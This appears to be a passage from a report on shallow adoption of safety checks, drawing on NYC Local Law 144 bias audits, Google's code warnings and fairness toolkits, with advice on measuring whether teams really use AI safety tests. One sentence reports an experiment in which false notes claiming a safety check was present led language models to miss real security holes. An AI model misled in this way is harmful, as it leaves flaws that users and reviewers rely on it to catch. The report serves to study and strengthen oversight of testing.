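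### Bias audits in New York

Shallow adoption can also follow from a legal requirement. New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated tools to help choose whom to hire or promote to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish the results and tell applicants about the tool.

The audits report impact ratios, which compare how often a tool selects people from different groups. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the impact ratio for women is 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8. US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratio but doesn't set a minimum.

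For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched for these audits in the autumn of 2023. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, looking through its website and job listings as an applicant might. Across 391 employers, they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Only 11 employers had published both.

These numbers don't show that the other employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if it plays a large enough part in the decision, so two companies could use the same software and only one would need an audit. Employers judge for themselves whether the part is large enough. An employer with no published audit might also have no such tool, be waiting for an auditor, or have put the report where the students couldn't find it. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning outsiders can't tell whether an employer has complied.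 Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

The study also provides limited evidence about motives. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for a companion study thought many, if not most, tools on the market would fall below that level, and several said clients had paid for an audit and then not published it. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the study began. It didn't reply when the researchers contacted it, and it may have removed the report because it had stopped using the tool.

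Employers have a reason to hide bad results, since a published ratio below 0.8 could help someone sue them for discrimination, which might cost far more than the city's fines. The evidence fits the theory that employers publish mainly favorable audits, but it can't show why any particular employer published nothing. The sample also came largely from employers that had hired Cornell University graduates, so it may not represent other kinds of work.

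Even a published audit can be misleading. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected all 116 audits they could find up to early November 2024 and concluded that missing information about applicants' race or sex could hide low ratios. In the example above, suppose another 50 women and 50 men didn't state their sex, and the tool advanced 10 of the women and 25 of the men. The true ratio would be 0.67, but the audit would report 0.8.

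The city's own checks also seem to have been shallow. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the state comptroller found in December 2025 that the city's enforcement was "ineffective" and its compliance reviews inaccurate. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the city agency found one problem in its review of 32 companies, while state auditors found 17 potential ones.

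A company could make the same mistakes with its AI safety tests. If product teams decide whether a test applies, a missing result could mean the product is exempt or nobody ran the test. The company can avoid this by requiring every team to file a short record, even if it claims an exemption, and having someone outside the team check a sample of the exemptions. It should also separate the duty to report a failure from any punishment for having one, or teams will have the same reason as New York's employers to keep quiet.

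### Which consequences have researchers shown?

The most direct consequence of shallow adoption is that failures remain in the product, and the evidence for this is strong. During Google's 2009 review week, for example, engineers fixed only 16% of the warnings they reviewed, although many of the rest were minor.

A second possible consequence is false assurance, where managers believe a product is safer than it is because a test exists. New York provides some evidence of this. Gerchick and colleagues quote early news reports saying companies would have to prove their hiring software "isn't sexist or racist", although the law only required them to publish numbers. A city official who relied on the agency's review of 32 companies would also have thought compliance was much better than the state auditors did.

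To show that false assurance makes products more dangerous, a study would have to find that it leads managers to approve releases they would otherwise have delayed. Researchers could show managers the same product with either "90% of teams have adopted this test" or the full set of rates from the worked example, and compare their decisions. Liu and Gao's experiment, described earlier, comes close. False notes that a safety check was present led language models to miss real security holes, though people may be more or less sceptical than the models were.

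Shallow adoption may also reduce trust in later warnings, as bad warnings did among Google's developers. Developers would plausibly take good warnings less seriously too if they saw colleagues ignore them every week without consequences, but Google's experience can't show this.

Finally, a team that has passed an automated test may see less need for an expert to examine its product, especially when money is short. Several participants in Balayn and colleagues' study worried that toolkits would narrow people's thinking about harm, but the researchers found no evidence that the toolkits made participants consider other kinds of harm more or less. The study was small and its interviews lasted an hour or two, so it couldn't detect a change that builds up over several budget cycles.

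### Does shallow use get deeper?

Defenders of checklists and mandatory tests can reply that shallow use is a first step. A team that installs a test for appearances may start using it properly after a bad incident or when a new manager arrives. It might never have installed one otherwise.

There is some evidence that training and experience make shallow adoption less likely. The ten newcomers in Balayn and colleagues' study didn't naturally think about fairness before the tutorial. Afterwards they discussed how their models might treat groups unfairly and what they could do about it, though sometimes superficially. More experienced people were also less likely to take a toolkit at face value. Six of the ten newcomers took it at face value, compared with four of nine people with some experience and two of 11 with a lot.

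That pattern could mean people become more thoughtful with practice, but the researchers didn't follow anyone over time, and thoughtful people may be more likely to stay in the field. The numbers are also small, and a gap as large as the one between newcomers and the most experienced group would arise by chance about 8% of the time. Contact with other people may matter more than time spent with the tool. All ten participants who had worked with researchers or with teams from several disciplines chose metrics to suit the task. If that contact is what helped, a company can't count on shallow use deepening by itself, and it should arrange for experts to discuss the results with product teams.

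Voria, Lambiase and colleagues (2024) study what leads practitioners to adopt fairness toolkits, including habit. Habit would probably keep a team running a test after the initial enthusiasm has gone, but it could also keep the team running the test regularly while ignoring the results.

Wright and colleagues criticize Local Law 144 harshly but credit it with achieving "first steps". They think its main benefit may be making employers stop and discuss what their tools do. One employer told them it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York. Later, Gerchick and colleagues found audits for only about 2% of the 500 largest US companies more than a year after the law took effect. The two studies used different samples, so comparing them can't show whether compliance rose or fell. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* says the comptroller's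 audit covered the period up to June 2025, two years after the law took effect, and that the city agency has promised to adopt most of the recommendations. If employers' use of audits deepens now, outside pressure will probably be a major reason.

Code provides better evidence of how use changes over time, because projects keep a record of every edit. Hu and colleagues found that the number of suppressions in a project generally grew. One project, Buildbot, started with none and ended with 157. This growth isn't clear evidence of neglect, because the projects also grew, and the number sometimes jumped when developers paid more attention to warnings. In one project, a single change added 55 suppressions. Such jumps mainly came from focused efforts to fix some warnings and suppress the rest. Some suppressions disappeared within months, while others were still there after eight years. These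 ten projects therefore show no general tendency for use to deepen or decay. At Google, shallow use of FindBugs never deepened, and engineers acted on similar warnings only after the company changed how it delivered them.

There is less evidence on AI. Deng and colleagues reviewed 161 studies and found that toolkits and guidelines were spreading. They call for more research that follows practitioners over time, and they want regulators to put real accountability ahead of procedural compliance. For now, a company that introduces a test expecting teams to make fuller use of it over time should set a date to check whether they have. If the 36 teams that installed the test were fixing 40% of the failures they read in January and are still fixing 40% in July, waiting longer probably won't help.

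### Measuring more than installation

Adoption counts are popular because they are easy to collect and usually go up. City & State (2026) reported in August on a state audit that criticized New York City for relying on its agencies to report their own AI tools. The city's spokesperson pointed out that its latest annual report had documented a record number of tools. A longer list is useful, but it doesn't show whether anyone has tested the listed tools.

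The fix rate shows more, but a team can raise it without fixing anything extra. Suppose a team finds 20 failures and fixes 8, for a fix rate of 40%. If it removes the prompts behind 10 of the failures it didn't fix, it will find 10, fix the same 8 and report 80%. It could also close reports without repairing the product, or block only the exact wording of a prompt. To make this harder, the central team can control the list of prompts, count exceptions as unfixed, and test repairs with new wordings. It should also report severe failures separately.

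A company can check several stages at once by planting failures. For example, the central team could alter a test copy of the refund assistant so that it reveals an invented customer's address, then see whether the product team runs the test, notices the leak and fixes it within a week. If the product team doesn't, the records should show where the process stopped. The altered copy must never reach real customers, and the central team should reveal the exercise soon afterwards so that nobody spends days on a planted fault.

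Planted failures give a rough answer fairly quickly. If the central team planted 20 across the company and product teams fixed two, the 95% interval for the true fix rate would run from about 1% to 32%. That range couldn't distinguish the 11% in the worked example from 25%, but it would rule out anything close to 90%. Teams can game this measure if they learn to recognize the plants, perhaps because the invented customers have similar names, or if they warn one another when an exercise begins. A team might then fix the planted failures promptly and leave the real ones. Disguised copies of old, real failures would be harder to spot.

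Incident reviews can reveal failures that no test covered. When a product harms someone, reviewers can ask whether a suitable test existed and, if so, at which stage its use stopped. Facebook's count of bugs that its security tool should have caught is a simple version of this. But this evidence comes late, and a dangerous product with few users may have no incidents at all. A team can also label an incident a customer-service complaint, or insist that no test could have caught it. Someone outside the team should therefore classify incidents and check a sample of ordinary complaints for mislabelled incidents.

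Another measure, suggested by the comptroller's audit, is to have a second group repeat some of the reviews. The difference between one problem and 17 revealed far more about the city's enforcement than the number of completed reviews did. Each month, a central specialist at the invented company could re-examine two changes that product teams had passed, using 2 of the central team's 24 monthly examinations. She should choose the changes at random after the teams have filed their results, so that teams can't prepare for the ones she will pick.

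Wright and colleagues cite a long line of research showing that measurements become less reliable when people use them to make decisions, especially for results close to a cutoff. If the invented company paid a bonus to every team with a fix rate above 80%, many teams would probably report rates just above that. Combining measures helps, because a team that raises its fix rate by hiding failures will report suspiciously few of them and do badly when a specialist repeats its tests. Teams also have less reason to distort the numbers if the central team uses them mainly to decide which teams need help.
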